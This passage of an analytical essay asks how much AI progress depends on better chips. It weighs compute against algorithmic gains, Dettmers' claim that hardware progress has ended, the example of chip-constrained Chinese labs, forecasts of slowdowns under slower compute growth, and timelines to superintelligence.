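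Davidson thinks the resulting error is small in practice, because companies probably compare each model with one only a few months older. In another of his invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. At the 2025 scale, the new methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, which is still a large gain for one year with no extra compute. He wants AI companies to publish the real figures, because outsiders can only guess at them.

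### Untangling the causes

Experiments show that more compute and better methods can each improve training without the other. Hoffmann's team got lower losses from more compute while keeping the method much the same. The NanoGPT contestants reached a fixed loss 31 times as fast on the same hardware. But these experiments used models far smaller than those at the frontier, where companies change the chips, data, model design and reinforcement learning together and publish little about any of them. The frontier record is therefore consistent with quite different estimates of how much each factor contributed.

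Some of the credit may be impossible to divide between hardware and model design. Patel and Han argue that research on model design has been valuable mainly for making large amounts of compute usable, rather than for saving compute. As runs get bigger, training can become unstable or exhaust the chips' memory, and many famous innovations fix these problems. The fixes were needed only because of the extra hardware, which would have been wasted without them.

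Better methods also take hardware to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

METR estimated that AI assistance caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that allowing for this brings the share due to AI below half. In his equation, ten times as much compute for experiments makes progress 2.8 times as fast if the researchers stay the same. The equation's exponents are assumptions, though he says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation.

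This makes McCandlish's 10^26 less reassuring, because it covers only the training of a finished model and leaves out all the trial runs that taught Anthropic how to train it with so little compute. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work, not for the final training of released models. Chips can therefore contribute a good deal to progress that is usually attributed entirely to algorithms.

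## What happens to AI if chips stop improving

If silicon chips stopped improving after this year and no new material was ready, AI companies could still buy more of the same chips and improve their methods, so progress would probably slow rather than stop. How much it slowed would depend on how much of the growth in computing comes from better chips, and on how long the other sources of progress can last.

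### The share that comes from better chips

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold, better chips account for about 22% of the growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.4 / ln 4.5).

OpenAI's recent growth shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while their computing capacity grew from the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Electrical power therefore rose 9.5-fold and computing capacity 17-fold, so better chips contributed a factor of about 1.8.

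Better chips account for much more of the growth in the world's total supply:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Part due to better chips | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (illustration) | 4.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 22% |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–25 | 4.1-fold | 1.3-fold (per watt) | 21% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5-fold | 1.49-fold (per dollar) | 44% |

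The leading AI companies' computing has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply does, and nearly half of their growth would come from better chips. A halt in chip progress would therefore do more damage in the early 2030s than today.

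### Money, electricity and factories

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Suppose it reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and the leading companies already use most of the supply. For computing power to keep growing fourfold a year, spending would then have to grow 2.7-fold a year if chips keep improving at the recent rate, or fourfold if they stop. Spending would reach a tenth of world output in about 28 months with improving chips and 20 months without them, a difference of only eight months.

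The world's stock of AI computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because the chips already bought keep working. If the stock has just tripled in a year, two-thirds of it is new. Adding that same amount every year, with no better chips and nothing wearing out, would triple the stock again in three years instead of one.

Chip prices could also fall. Epoch AI estimates that Google gets about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar from its TPU v6e as Nvidia's customers get from the GB300. The comparison favors Google because it pays close to production cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's large profit margin. If competition removed the whole difference, buyers would gain the equivalent of more than two years of recent chip progress without any change to the transistors.

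Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Companies can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months. A data centre usually takes one to two years, though xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. A large power plant takes two to three years, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what one project earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow the growth of computing. On its previous trend, OpenAI's stock of computing would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess is that longer lead times delay this to about 2035.

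Factories are already a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that the big cloud companies would spend more if there were enough capacity to make advanced logic and memory. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are among the most constrained. Electricity and permits could matter more later, and SemiAnalysis (2026) calls a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to the American build-out. A new channel material wouldn't help with either problem at first, because it would need its own production lines.

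### The case that chips are already finished

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks meaningful hardware progress is already over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that this rules out artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do everything people can, including physical work. He is an expert on running models with numbers that use fewer bits, one of the main sources of recent hardware gains.

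He argues that smaller transistors have improved the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than the efficiency of fetching the numbers it needs. In his view, graphics processors stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He thinks any further change to number formats will be a trade-off, and that better ways of connecting chips within a rack will run out in 2026 or 2027.

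Dettmers combines this with a broader claim that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Improving chips used to supply that growth at a roughly steady cost. If chips stop improving, the cost has to grow exponentially, so in December 2025 he predicted that scaling would last one or two more years. He doesn't expect a superintelligence to solve the problem by designing better hardware or software, since he considers both close to their physical optimum. He also makes an argument against AGI that has little to do with chips, which is that robots will have limited impact because data from the physical world cost too much to collect.

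Price data contradict the claim about 2018. Epoch AI counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so shorter numbers don't inflate its figures. Even with this adjustment, performance per dollar grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The matrix circuits can't explain this growth, because the H100 already had them. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year. However, these figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and a chip runs well below its peak when it is waiting for data.

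The data on memory support Dettmers much better. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit arithmetic speed has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, that is about a 130-fold gain in arithmetic speed and an eightfold gain in memory. Chip prices doubled about every five years, so bandwidth per dollar has doubled about once a decade. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory have gained far less from new chips than the growth in arithmetic speed suggests.

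Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, replied a week later that AI is far from making full use of the chips it has. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. He also calls models a lagging indicator, because the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect the largest clusters of new chips.

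Fu is right that there is unused capacity, but it is limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would equal 1.7 years of recent chip progress, and even perfect utilisation would equal only four years. This is another gain that developers can make only once. Some of the idle time comes from the memory problem Dettmers describes, which better software can reduce but not remove.

The two disagree less about what AI is good for. In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers advised listeners to use AI agents or be left behind.

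His essay also contains a good argument against its own conclusion. He says that Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, have shown that a company can reach frontier performance with few resources. If better methods can replace that much hardware, AI could keep improving after chips stop improving.

### Chinese labs as a partial test

Chinese developers have been short of advanced chips for years because of American export controls and because Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

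That is a 14-fold gap. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a fourteenth of the compute should be about 20 months behind. But Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores in December 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models on public release. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

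This is weak evidence that hardware matters much less than the compute trend implies, because comparing two sites doesn't show how many chips each developer uses, and Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for much of this business. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. So the company behind the three-month figure apparently depends a good deal on foreign hardware.

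Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. Distillation makes catching up cheaper because somebody else has already paid for the computing that produced the answers. If everyone's chips stopped improving, it would help the leaders much less, since they would have no stronger model to copy.

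Some of the Chinese success comes from adapting to worse hardware. DeepSeek, for example, designed its v4 model partly to run on Huawei's chips (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). Although the comparison is good evidence that a follower can stay close with less computing power, it gives little reason to think the whole field could advance as fast without better chips.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tried to calculate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs to complete software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months.

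Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, algorithmic progress depends on experiments, and β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so algorithmic progress also depends on the growth of compute. Because the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates in the past, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

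To check this, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models in which each size was trained in nearly the same way. The horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. When the researchers allowed for the levelling-off, even week-long tasks at 50% reliability were delayed by seven years instead of two.

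This forecast assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the old rate, so a halt would cause a further delay. OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same rate as the horizon. Without a 1.49-fold annual gain from chips, compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, and the horizon's doubling time in the model would rise from 7 months to about 10.5. A thousandfold longer horizon, or ten doublings, would take almost nine years instead of about six.

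There are two good reasons to doubt the result. Epoch AI has since found that time horizons grew two to three times as fast once reasoning models arrived, so progress was less steady than the model requires. The model also leaves out researchers' work. When an appendix adds human staff, halving compute growth still cuts progress by about 45%, rather than 50%. But the number of human staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, and AI researchers could multiply much faster.

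*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how countries could verify limits on AI, accounts for AI's own contribution to research. It models the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. In the model, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, and research using the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

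Suppose, purely for illustration, that the whole stretch would take five years at its starting speed. In the model, it takes about 15 months if research compute quadruples every year, 16 months without better chips, and about 23 months with no growth in compute at all. Losing chip improvements adds only about a month because AI speeds up the research itself. Whitfill and colleagues assume this effect doesn't occur, and that assumption explains most of the difference between delays of years and delays of months.

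### How much room is left elsewhere

Forethought estimates that the effective compute available to AI could grow by about 23 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, if the energy comes from Earth. Better software could provide about 12 of these, better chip technology about 6, and the production of more chips about 5. If chips stopped improving, about 17 would remain.

Forethought estimates how much more efficient AI software could become by comparing AI training with human learning. A human uses about 10^24 operations to learn over a lifetime, and Forethought assumed in March 2025 that GPT-6 would train with 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, software would have to become five orders of magnitude more efficient to match the brain. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for gains beyond that, because people study for only a small part of their lives, often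 from poor material, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning method. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The GPT-6 figure was too high. Colossus 2, running for nine months at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, would perform about 1.4 × 10^28 operations. If the best models of 2026 used 10^27 instead, they are three orders of magnitude above the brain, and the total for software falls from 12 to 10. The figure for the brain is just as uncertain. It corresponds to 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, and Joseph Carlsmith's main range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

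Conventional chips can achieve only two of the six orders of magnitude of improvement in chip technology. The other four require approaching the Landauer limit, which no known channel material would make possible by itself.

Forethought estimates how far chip production could grow by multiplying two factors. AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%, and solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. AI is already using up the hundredfold increase. SemiAnalysis expects data centres to add 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 alone, which would use about 1.4% of the world's electricity if it ran continuously.

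The solar figure is hard to believe because it amounts to about half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, and typical panels convert only about a fifth of the light that falls on them. Panels covering 1% of the planet, an area about half the size of the United States, would supply roughly 11 times today's energy use. Combined with the hundredfold increase in AI's share, that would increase the energy available to AI by three orders of magnitude instead of five.

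Even with these corrections, software and production offer about 13 orders of magnitude of improvement, far more than any new channel material could. This estimate doesn't show how fast developers could make those gains. Dettmers would reject the software figure, since he thinks the transformer is already close to the best that physics allows.

### AI as a materials scientist

AI might also speed up the development of new materials, which it is already good at proposing. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which looked stable enough to make. Researchers at Berkeley then reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, though outside chemists who reanalysed the data concluded that none of the 41 was new.

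Fabrication problems, not a shortage of candidate materials, are holding up post-silicon chips. Researchers have known about graphene, nanotubes and molybdenum disulfide for decades or longer, but they still lack low-resistance contacts, a way to dope a sheet three atoms thick, and wafers on which nearly every transistor works. AI could simulate contacts, suggest growth recipes and find patterns in defects, but somebody still has to process a wafer to test an idea.

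A wafer spends about three months in a leading-edge factory. If a new process needs 40 rounds of changes, each building on the last, the rounds take ten years however quickly anyone analyses the results. Choosing changes more cleverly could halve the number of rounds and cut the time to five years, and testing many variations on each wafer could cut it further. Engineers can speed up ageing tests with heat and high voltage, but they still have to confirm that a new material fails in the same way under normal use. Manufacturers then need tools, which take 12 to 18 months to deliver, and a new factory if they can't adapt existing ones.

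Dettmers goes too far when he says that a superintelligence would not speed up the development and manufacturing of memory chips, since running fewer failed experiments would save time at every stage. Robots could also shorten construction. But an AI that could do fifteen years of chip development in three or four would already be an extraordinary scientist, and it would have reached that level while running on silicon chips.

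### Which comes first?

Some forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive long before any new channel material does. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, puts its arrival around the end of 2027. Others have been much more cautious. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a trend-breaking breakthrough. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain and gave a median date of 2050 for AGI.

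| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence in *AI 2027* | About the end of 2027 |
| Month-long software tasks at 50% reliability, on the old trend | 2029 |
| The same milestone with slower growth in compute | 2033 |
| Conventional chips reach their efficiency ceiling at the recent rate | About 2039 |
| Atom-thin channels in mainstream logic, on imec's roadmap | 2041–2043 |
| Kurzweil's Singularity | 2045 |
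| Cotra's 2020 median for AGI | 2050 |

Events in 2026 favour the earlier dates. In November, Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude runs on ordinary silicon chips, so silicon has already supported a proof that the best human mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years.

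The later dates still deserve some weight. Progress in mathematics and programming may not carry over to fields where nobody can check an answer quickly, and money or electricity could run short before 2030. In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast forward to 2040, which still leaves a 50% chance of a later date. If superintelligence takes until the 2050s, atom-thin chips could be in wide use by then, although conventional designs may have little efficiency left to gain.
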